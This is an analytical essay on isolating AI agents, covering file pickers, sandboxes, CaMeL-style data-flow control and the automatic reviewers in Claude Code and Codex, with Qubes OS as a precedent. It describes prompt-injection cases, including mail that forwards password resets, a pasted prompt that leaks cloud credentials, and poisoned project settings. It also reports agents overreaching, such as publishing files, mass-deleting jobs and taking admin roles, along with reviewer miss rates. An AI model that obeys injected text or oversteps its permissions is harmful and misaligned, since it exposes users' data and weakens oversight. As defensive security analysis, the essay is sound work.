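Polaris, a package for Windows XP from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, worked this way. A protected program ran in a restricted account that could not read the user's documents. When the user double-clicked a file, Polaris copied it to a folder the account could access, started a process to keep the copy and the original synchronized, and opened the copy in the program. If the user chose "Open" from inside the program, Polaris replaced the program's file dialog with its own. This trusted dialog had access to all of the user's files, but the program received only the one the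 user picked. A virus in a spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but could not search the rest of the disk.

From June 2005, 15 people in the laboratories, 10 elsewhere in the company and some outsiders used a test version. Its developers reported that most users were unaware of it most of the time, and that one executive worked with it for several days before learning it was there. Viruses ran in protected programs, and several users escaped harm. It would be hard to find more direct evidence that isolation can go unnoticed, but the group was small, many were the developers' colleagues, and nobody compared them with unprotected users.

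Polaris also had gaps. Many games and the encryption program PGP would not run under it. It also had trouble with spreadsheets that linked to other spreadsheets, which shows the weak point of the method. The user had pointed at one file, but the program needed a second that the user had never touched. Polaris did not limit network access either, so a virus could still send the open document to someone else.

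In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the idea from files to cameras, location, contacts and other resources. Their operating system supplies buttons that an application can place in its window but cannot draw or press. When the user presses the camera button in a chat program, for example, a trusted part of the system takes the photograph and hands that one picture to the program, which never gets control of the camera.

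The method fails if a program can trick someone into pressing the wrong button or fake the press, so the system guards against both. A button works only when it is fully visible and has stayed in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, which prevents a program from sliding it under a moving finger. The system accepts presses only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen. Roesner and colleagues tested an alternative in which the application drew its own copy and paste buttons and a trustworthy label beside the cursor showed what each really did. Participants followed the false button in 87% of the attacks.

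Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android applications to see how far the approach could go, and found 143 uses of protected resources. In 62% of these, the application needed the resource only in direct response to a user's action. Another 8% were scheduled uses, such as regular backups, which the user could approve once. After allowing for such cases, the researchers concluded that only five of the 100 applications needed permanent access. The design also matched what people already expected. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that applications could not use a resource such as the camera before the user pressed the relevant button. Opinion was even clearer that applications should not be able to do so.

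Developers would have had little work to do, since adding the buttons to Microsoft Word took about 145 lines of code. But the system was a research prototype, and the surveys asked about expectations. Unlike the Polaris pilot, the study did not follow people through weeks of ordinary work to see whether they noticed the isolation.

### When the agent does the choosing

All of this depends on a person pointing at the thing a program should have, and an agent takes over that choice. An agent told to fix a build decides for itself which files to open, which library to install and which sites to contact. The user has asked for a working build but hasn't pointed at any of these. Accesses without a matching user action were the awkward minority in the Android study, but they are nearly all of a coding agent's accesses, so the 62% and 95% figures can't be applied to coding agents.

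Letting the agent use the picker doesn't help. An agent that controls the screen could click on a file in a trusted dialog, but the click would show only the agent's choice, which a prompt injection may have determined. Roesner and colleagues' system would refuse such a click because it came from software. If the harness instead shows the user the file the agent chose and waits for approval, that is a permission prompt.

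A written request identifies a file less precisely than a click in a file picker does. People often name what they want the agent to work on, so a harness could grant access to any file the request mentions, but the agent may still have to guess which one the user means. The user who wrote "cancel my job" meant one particular job, and the agent guessed the wrong one. With a file picker, the user chooses the exact file before any program acts on it.

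People also paste in prompts they didn't write. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked the employee to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, it included instructions for Claude to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude complied 24 times. A harness that granted access to every file named in the request would have granted access to the credentials file. If the employee had needed to select that file by hand in a dialog, they would at least have had a chance to question why it was needed.

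A coarser kind of choice, made once at the start, carries over to agents. A developer who opens Claude Code in a project folder thereby chooses where its shell commands may write. A Cowork user picks a folder, and the virtual machine can access only that folder and Claude's own configuration folder on the host. Cowork can also attach a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files in it but not delete them. These choices feel natural because people have to tell the agent where to work anyway. They also require no knowledge of shell commands, which matters for office workers who could not judge a prompt about one.

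Even the choice to trust a folder has to be implemented carefully. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a project's settings file, and the hook ran as soon as a developer opened the project to look at it. This gave the attacker access to the computer, when the developer had meant to give the agent access to the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads such settings.

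Granting access to a folder is also much less precise than granting access to a single spreadsheet. The agent gets access to every file inside for the whole session, including any configuration file where someone left a password. The user could copy only the relevant files into a new folder for each task, which would restore most of the precision of Polaris but also bring back the chore that Polaris removed.

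## The view that the limit is the access agents need

An agent is useful largely because it can read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send the results to other people. On this view, even a sandbox that took no effort to use would have to either block that work or leave open the channel an attacker would use. Making sandboxes easier to use might persuade more people to turn them on, but it wouldn't make those people much safer.

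### An email assistant in a perfect virtual machine

Suppose an assistant sorts someone's mail and answers routine messages. It runs in a disposable virtual machine that starts instantly, never interrupts its user and has no security flaws. The assistant can't reach any files on the user's laptop, but it can still read the mailbox, because its answers depend on earlier messages, and it can send mail.

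An attacker then writes to the assistant. In an example from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the attacker claims that the user wants password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. If the model obeys, the attacker can request a reset for one of the user's other accounts, receive the link and take over the account. Every step uses access that the user granted on purpose, and the virtual machine works as intended throughout.

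Tighter settings don't help much. A network rule that allows connections only to the mail server doesn't stop this attack, because legitimate and stolen messages both go through that server. Keeping the mail password outside the machine, as Anthropic does with GitHub credentials, prevents the attacker from stealing the password but not from using the account through the agent. Letting the assistant write drafts but not send them would stop the forwarding, but the user would then have to send every reply. Data might also leak in other ways, since Willison notes that a tool can send it out by loading an image or showing a link for the user to click.

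The perfect virtual machine reduces the right-hand side of the adoption condition to zero, so people might well use it. But r, the share of harm that isolation prevents, is also close to zero for theft from the mailbox. The agent's access therefore limits the effectiveness of isolation more than its adoption. A survey that counted sandboxes would record this user as protected, even though their mail could still be stolen.

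### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the general problem the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending the private data out. This works because a model receives its user's instructions and the content it reads as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide whether to follow it.

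An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent that browses the web without private data has nothing to leak, and one that summarises confidential files offline can't send them anywhere. But people can give an agent all three without noticing. A single MCP server for GitHub did this, because strangers could file public issues, the server could read private repositories, and the agent could publish what it found in a pull request.

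Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this kind between 2023 and mid-2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route attackers used to send data out. No vendor can do that for users who connect tools from several suppliers, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

This is sound advice, but an email assistant can't follow it and still do its job. The advice also covers only data theft, and an agent can do harm without leaking anything, for example by paying a forged invoice.

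### How CaMeL controls where data can go

Capability isolation lets an agent keep all three kinds of access but restricts how it combines them. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

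1. The first model sees the request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends a reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only an email address from it.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
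5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list Bob's address as trusted, the reminder goes out without a prompt. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

If the email also contains the instruction to forward password resets, the second model may try to follow it, but it can return only an address. The program has no line that searches for password resets, and the first model, which wrote the program, never reads the instruction that might have made it add one.

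A cleverer attacker would get the second model to return the attacker's own address. Willison proposed a design with two such models in 2023, but it didn't track where values came from, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL detects the substitution at the fifth step.

CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, so a policy can also stop the agent from sending a confidential document to someone without permission to see it. A virtual machine can't distinguish a permitted email from a forbidden one, because both cross its boundary as ordinary mail.

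### What the protection costs in finished work

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, and 35 attacker goals that researchers can hide in the content the agent reads. The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Reruns by other researchers support the security claim, but the agent finished far fewer tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, and few attacks on it succeeded.

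For *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. A few attacks got through with the checks off. Turning them on blocked every attack but cut the number of completed runs by about half, to 18 of 48. The count was 18 with both models they tried, which suggests that the policies set the limit and a better model wouldn't have raised it much. Both reruns come from researchers presenting a rival system, who had less reason than CaMeL's designers to get the best performance from it.

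CaMeL also makes agents less successful because it plans before seeing any data, and this loss does seem to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. With the policies off, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The results don't show how the strongest models cope with policies, which the researchers left off partly because any choice of them would have been arbitrary.

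The same researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and measured how often attacks succeed without CaMeL. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Running CaMeL on each agent brought the rate to 0.5% or less for every model. For the newest models, the benchmark therefore shows a clear drawback and hardly any benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted to their target have beaten every frontier model in a large test.

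In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to how defended agents are usually compared with undefended ones. Researchers typically require the defended agent to finish without human help, then compare it with an undefended agent that would keep stopping for approval in a real product. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without any approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3% of the tasks this way. Their own agent, Prudentia, which tracks where data came from and plans around the policies, finished 59.1%.

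By this measure, controlling data flow saves users time, much as a sandboxed shell does, unless they already work in bypass mode.

### Which tasks the policies block

Some tasks fail because a rule is too crude to distinguish legitimate actions from harmful ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a test in which an agent could pay only those on a list of known payees. Even with no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

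Other tasks fail because the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that contains ten jobs. An agent that reads the email and then does the jobs is letting untrusted text determine its actions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once and then do all ten jobs, whereas approving each action separately would take ten approvals.

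Garby and colleagues built a similar exception into their own agent, which completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the exception, the agent blocks this attack but also can't do the task when the file is genuine. CaMeL failed on the same case, which its designers consider outside its scope.

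I think this is the best evidence for the access view. The user has let the document's contents determine what the agent does, so a rule about where data came from can't separate a real bill from a forged one. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the bill should contain.

Policies are even harder to write for agents that work through a screen. A policy can refer to a tool that sends email, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts CaMeL to such agents without any policies. The first model has to write a plan covering every screen it can foresee, with about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for an AgentDojo task.

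The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. It kept 28% when only the first attempt counted. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch already in its plan.

Defences may also make other kinds of agent less useful when their work is unpredictable. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks change more than AgentDojo's, found that GPT-4o performed much worse with each defence it tested than with none. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may plan better for surprises.

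When agents delegate to other agents, part of the problem can be fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent passed on as part of a request. The next agent therefore treated the instruction as its user's and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending data through a separate channel that the planning model can't read stopped every attack in their benchmark. It lowered the success rate on delegation tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

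### Who writes the policy

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain security policies, and that balancing security against user fatigue is hard. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires users to think about policies, and admits he hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

Researchers have proposed many ways to make this easier. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. CaMeL isn't among them, because its policies apply to a whole product. The survey looks for three qualities:

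- Low effort, for instance because the user can write rules in ordinary language or a model predicts them from the request. Twelve systems aim for this.
- A formal specification, meaning that the rules have a precise structure grounded in established security principles. Eleven have one.
- Deterministic enforcement, where ordinary code or the user, and not a model, decides whether an action breaks a rule. Twelve have this.

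Five of the low-effort systems also enforce their rules deterministically, and two have formal specifications, but none has both. Prudentia nearly has all three qualities, but it requires the user to step in too often to count as low effort. Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is achievable. The qualities are in tension, though, because rules in plain English are easy to write, but a model that has to interpret them can misread them or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

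They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most relied on asking the user each time, and users had little control when the agents didn't ask. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance, while its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that action to "Needs approval". The commercial agents were better than the research systems at letting users change their decisions later, which only six of the 21 research systems clearly allow. Even so, when the user reopened an old Cowork session, it still had access to a folder.

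Writing policies is a usability cost. Suppose the email assistant sends 20 messages a day, three to people outside the user's address book. A rule that trusts only the address book produces three prompts a day. A rule that trusts anyone who has written to the user produces fewer prompts, but it trusts too many people, including the attacker. Trusting the address book and the company directory might cut the prompts to one a day and keep most of the protection, but someone has to think of that rule and keep the directory current. In the adoption condition, this work adds to S, the cost of setup, while a poor rule raises q, the share of tasks the sandbox blocks, or lowers r.

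To that extent, the access view becomes a version of the friction view. Better defaults could spare users much of the work, as could letting them reuse saved rules or grant access to a file by selecting it. Programmers can also do the work for users. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova have the programmer build the policy into the language in which the agent writes its code. Their example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and can obtain a trusted entry only by calling one particular function. This approach suits a single-purpose product better than it suits someone who connects a new tool every week.

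But expert effort doesn't recover everything. Garby and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues' system completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them, while CaMeL completed seven. The system's designers concluded that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A simpler way to write rules won't help with those tasks. The user has to vouch for the data, accept the risk or do without the task.

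### Coding agents that need less

Many coding tasks need little from outside the sandbox. To fix a bug, an agent usually needs the repository, a way to run the tests and perhaps some packages. The cloud version of Codex works offline by default once it has installed its packages.

Nobody seems to have measured directly how much outside access coding tasks need, but *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. Its system, TACIT, makes an agent write its actions in a restricted form of the programming language Scala. The compiler rejects any code that uses a file, command or network connection without the corresponding capability. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub, the model MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% under TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five issues. This shows that strict access control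 need not make a coding agent much less effective, but the test didn't measure how little access the agent could work with. TACIT also can't check what an outside command does once it starts, so its designers recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

TACIT also weakens the access view by showing that an agent can sometimes use a secret without seeing it. Odersky and colleagues put API keys and confidential documents in a project and wrapped their contents so that the agent's code could process them but not print or send them. A separate, trusted model could read and summarise the documents, and the summary stayed wrapped. No secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models, which still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the legitimate work. Without the wrapping, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in eight of the 11 trials in which the user's own request was malicious.

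The protection took about 1,000 lines of shared code, plus a few hundred more for each new kind of work in the customer-service tests. A company might write that much code for its own agents, but a freelancer probably wouldn't.

How far an agent can be isolated therefore depends on the access its task requires, which can change quickly. An agent that repairs code offline cannot send anything out. If its user connects it to the issue tracker so that it can read and reply to bug reports, it has the same problem as the email assistant.

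## The view that automatic review can replace most isolation

A coding agent that replies to bug reports on GitHub could also publish private code there, and a network rule that allows access to github.com permits both. A model that reviews the agent's actions can tell the two apart because it can consider what the user asked for, what the agent is about to send and who will be able to read it. If that reviewer also works without prompting the user or needing configuration, there may be little reason to use a sandbox for everyday work.

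Under automatic review, a model instead of a person judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs containers, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

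A network rule could have stopped the public upload. The mass deletion and the administrator role are harder for a sandbox to prevent, because the agent was misusing rights it already held and probably needed some of them for its work.

The other argument for automatic review is convenience. Anthropic judged in March 2026 that sandboxing is "safe but high-maintenance", and a reviewer with sensible defaults avoids most of that maintenance.

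### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its reviewer for Claude Code auto mode. In the March design it worked roughly like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control.
2. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. This includes shell commands, web requests, MCP tools and changes to files elsewhere.
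3. The classifier makes a quick first pass and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it makes a slower second pass in which it reasons about the case.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the refusal.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user.

The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. It would therefore block an agent that guessed which job the user meant by "cancel my job". It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start.

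Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out Claude's explanations so that Claude can't argue for a bad action, and the results of earlier actions because hostile text would appear there. A separate check scans those results and warns Claude about suspicious content.

This design has a drawback, which Anthropic accepts. If the agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. For the same reason, I doubt that this kind of reviewer solves the problem of the forged bill. When the user has asked the agent to pay whatever bill a file contains, a reviewer that never reads the file can't detect that someone has replaced it.

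### Two wrong refusals in 500 actions

Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Stage of review | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

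If automatic review wrongly refuses 0.4% of actions, a session with 500 reviewed actions would have two wrong refusals on average. About 87% of such sessions would have at least one if the errors are independent. This rate is tolerable because Claude usually finds another way to do the task, and the user may never hear about the refusal. Most sessions are also probably much shorter. According to Anthropic's August announcement, only about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May had included any refusal, right or wrong.

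The first pass alone would have wrongly blocked about 42 of those 500 actions. Adding the second pass removes nearly all of these refusals but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions as the first pass alone would. Anthropic could have used a stricter reviewer but chose not to because of the friction it would cause, which is much the same reason that vendors loosen their sandboxes.

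The 17% represents about nine missed actions out of only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't help much with these errors.

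These rates also describe an early version of auto mode. By August, it was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment, while 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. However, users chose their own modes and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average.

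An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a better idea of how much review adds against prompt injection. In Codex, 19.03% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when it had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. No attacks succeeded against the three newest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so review could add little. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test, so the 5.83% figure may have changed.

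### Predicting what a particular user would allow

Auto mode starts everyone with the same rules, but people differ in what they want to share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a model that learns each user's preferences. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions each about which data it could pass to tools such as a travel-booking service or a bank. The model predicted a person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences.

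The model matched 85.1% of users' decisions overall, and 94.4% when counting only its high-confidence predictions. For a user with no history, accuracy was 66.9%, or about one wrong prediction in three. Having the user's answers to one to four earlier requests improved accuracy by 10.8%. A product could therefore ask a new user a few questions and then rarely interrupt them, as long as it still asked when the model was unsure.

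But these figures measure agreement with the user, not safety. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it about 78% of the time. Only 3% of participants never shared more than the task required. A perfect predictor would copy those mistakes, and faster than the user could make them. Participants also judged imaginary situations, in which a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

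People gave standing permission in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment, compared with 22.2% of those about finance. A predictor can learn this sensible difference, but it seems better suited to sparing people questions about film preferences than to deciding who gets their bank details.

### Errors of judgement and errors in the boundary

An automatic reviewer can reach different verdicts on similar actions, whereas a network rule that blocks an address blocks it every time. Anthropic itself wrote in May 2026 that any probabilistic defence will sometimes miss, and that model-level protection therefore "can't stand alone".

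In one example, an employee pasted in a colleague's prompt without noticing that it included an instruction to send out Amazon credentials. The request came from the user, so a reviewer that checks actions against the user's request had no reason to block it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access work in such a case. By August, it had set auto mode to refuse certain actions, including leaking secrets, even when the user asks for them. This solves part of the problem, but the classifier still has to recognise the leak, and in March it missed about one in 18 synthetic leaks.

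Boundaries also depend on judgement, but a person exercises it in advance. When Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, the proxy enforced its list correctly, but the list allowed something it should not have. A fixed rule is more predictable than a reviewer, but if the rule is wrong, every attacker can exploit it every time until somebody fixes it.

I think a more serious weakness of review is that the classifier judges only the agent's commands, while much of the danger lies in what programs do once those commands start them. By default, auto mode lets Claude install packages that the project already lists. If one of them is malicious, it can steal data without the classifier reviewing its actions, but a sandbox would still restrict it.

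An automatic reviewer also needs upkeep. Auto mode initially trusts only the project folder and the repository's own remote copies. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it blocks pushing code to the company's other repositories or writing to a team's cloud storage until someone lists these places as trusted. Listing them is the same kind of work as listing every folder and domain an agent might need, though there is less of it.

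Anthropic now recommends isolation less strongly for users of automatic review. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that "we continue to recommend using it in isolated environments". Its current documentation treats isolation as a requirement for bypass mode, but only as an extra layer for unattended runs in auto mode. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves.

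### From research preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for one type of subscription. From 14 August, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers and developers who paid through the API still had to opt in.

That distinction no longer exists. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code from version 2.1.283. That version was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) described the change. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Organisations can still turn auto mode off.

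Many people who never set up a sandbox now have an automatic reviewer. Anyone who used to work in bypass mode on an unprotected laptop is clearly better off. Someone who ran the agent in a container because they were afraid of bypass mode might now decide the container is unnecessary, and would then lose its protection against malicious packages.

### Whether review displaces the sandbox

The adoption condition suggests that some people would make that decision for sensible reasons. In the invented example, an unprotected user loses an average of $1 per task. A reviewer that prevents 83% of the harm saves $0.83 at almost no cost. A sandbox can then save at most another $0.17, but even the convenient version costs $0.53, so a user who would have adopted it without the reviewer now has no reason to.

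But the 83% is the share of overreaching actions that auto mode caught in March, and the reviewer does not examine thefts that happen inside an installed program. If the reviewer prevents none of that harm and the sandbox prevents 80% of the harm that gets past the reviewer, the convenient sandbox becomes worthwhile again once about 60% of the expected loss comes from such programs. Nobody knows the real share, and users have no good way to estimate it.

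Vendors can influence whether automatic review replaces isolation by how they connect the two. In Claude Code, the shell sandbox and auto mode are separate settings, and a user can enable either one alone. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent still works inside a sandbox, and a reviewer called Auto-review judges only the agent's requests to go beyond it. OpenAI states that Auto-review should complement good sandbox design, not replace it.

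Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate how the sandbox and the automatic reviewer divide the work. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused only seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

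Here review probably makes people more willing to keep the sandbox on, because it removes the prompts that had led some of them to switch to full access. The reviewer also has far less to get right, because the sandbox already contains most of what the agent does. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, and the sandbox makes its misses matter less often. But OpenAI requires its staff to use the sandbox, so their behavior doesn't show what people would choose for themselves.

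Nobody seems to have published data that would settle whether review displaces isolation. Anthropic's August announcement covers approvals, blocked commands and the severity of harm, but doesn't report how many auto-mode sessions also ran in a sandbox. The staged rollout of auto mode would allow a fairly good test. For several weeks after 14 August, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode by default, while Enterprise and API sessions did not. If sandbox use fell on the plans that switched and held steady elsewhere, review was probably displacing it. Anthropic would have to count containers and virtual machines as well as its own shell sandbox, because users who ran the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine have the most protection to lose.

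## What happened to earlier isolation systems

Sandboxes for AI agents are only a few years old, but operating systems, browsers and phones have confined programs for much longer. Some of those systems now protect billions of people. Others never gained many users, and the makers of at least one have permanently switched it off. Almost all of them required effort from somebody, so effort alone can't explain the difference. The outcome seems to depend more on who has to make the effort and whether that person is free to refuse.

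### Qubes OS

Qubes OS, a free desktop operating system first released in 2012, is the closest precedent for running an agent in a disposable virtual machine. It divides one computer into many virtual machines, called qubes. A user might keep work, banking and casual browsing in three separate qubes. Windows from all three appear on one desktop, each with a coloured border showing its qube. If a malicious attachment takes over the work qube, the attacker can read the work files but not the bank statements. Another qube handles the network card, so an attack on the network software doesn't reach the user's documents.

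Most qubes get their programs from a shared template. To add a program, the user installs it in the template and restarts the qubes that need it. Each restart resets everything in a qube except its home folder to the template's version, which removes any malware outside that folder. A disposable qube doesn't keep its home folder either, so a suspicious PDF opened in one leaves nothing behind.

Moving text or files between qubes takes extra steps. According to Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text*, the user copies the text normally, presses Ctrl+Shift+C to put it on a global clipboard, switches to a window in the other qube and presses Ctrl+Shift+V before pasting. Because nothing moves until the user presses those keys, a hijacked qube can't read what the user copies elsewhere. The global clipboard carries only plain text, and files need a separate command that specifies the destination.

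Programs that won't run are probably a much bigger obstacle than the extra steps. As an invented example, someone who copied text between qubes 40 times a day and lost three seconds each time would lose only two minutes. Qubes has trouble with anything that needs a graphics card. In the forum thread *Does QubesOS support paravirtualized 3d acceleration in Qubes (i.e. Virtio-GPU)?*, a user who asked about slow browsing learned that qubes draw their graphics on the main processor. The alternative was to buy a second graphics card and go through a complicated setup that gives it to one qube at a time. An older Qubes OS FAQ called the lack of shared graphics acceleration "mostly a security decision", because supporting it would have made the code that displays windows much more complex.

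The project estimates its number of users from the internet addresses that contact its update servers each month. As Qubes OS's *Statistics* explains, it can't count people this way if they download updates through Tor, a network that hides their addresses, so it assumes that they make as many requests per person as everyone else:

Tor users = Tor requests × (other users / other requests)

For instance, if 20,000 ordinary users made 400,000 requests, 100,000 requests through Tor would add 5,000 users to the estimate. The method is reasonable but rough, because it may count a laptop several times if it moves between networks, and may count several people as one if they share an office address.

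One participant in the forum thread *Whonix user base size*, which also cites figures from March 2019, put Qubes at "pushing 25K" users. The number is old and second-hand, but it probably indicates the right scale. By comparison, Flathub, an app store that serves only part of the Linux desktop, had over a million active users, according to an earlier count that *Estimated Active Flathub Users* builds on.

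Qubes OS (2020) surveyed more than 2,100 people who chose to take part. About 54% had Qubes installed, another 22% planned to install it, and about 60% worked in IT. Many gave hardware compatibility as a reason for not using Qubes or for giving it up, and the project said it had far too few people to test every combination of hardware. Only about 21% of respondents named Qubes as the operating system they found most comfortable, so at most about two in five of those who had it installed could have chosen it. In *What is stopping you from using QubesOS?*, a forum thread, one person was waiting for official graphics card support in order to play games.

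Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how much time Qubes takes from its users. The survey also reached mostly enthusiasts, who can explain their own hesitation but not why other people never tried it. Most people have never heard of Qubes, and many who have would see no reason to replace their operating system. The project takes friction seriously, and warns its developers in *Usability & UX* that "Software that is too complicated to use, is often unused."

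### Qubes in the newsroom

Journalists who used SecureDrop, which lets sources send them documents anonymously, had more reason than other users to put up with Qubes, and their existing system was worse. *When security matters* (McMahon, 2024) describes the older arrangement, in which a journalist downloaded a submission on one computer, carried it on a USB stick to a second, offline computer, decrypted it there and often used a third to email colleagues. Helsby (2020) warned that journalists short of time might bypass the offline computer. Newsrooms also reused the USB sticks, and someone had to install every security update by hand.

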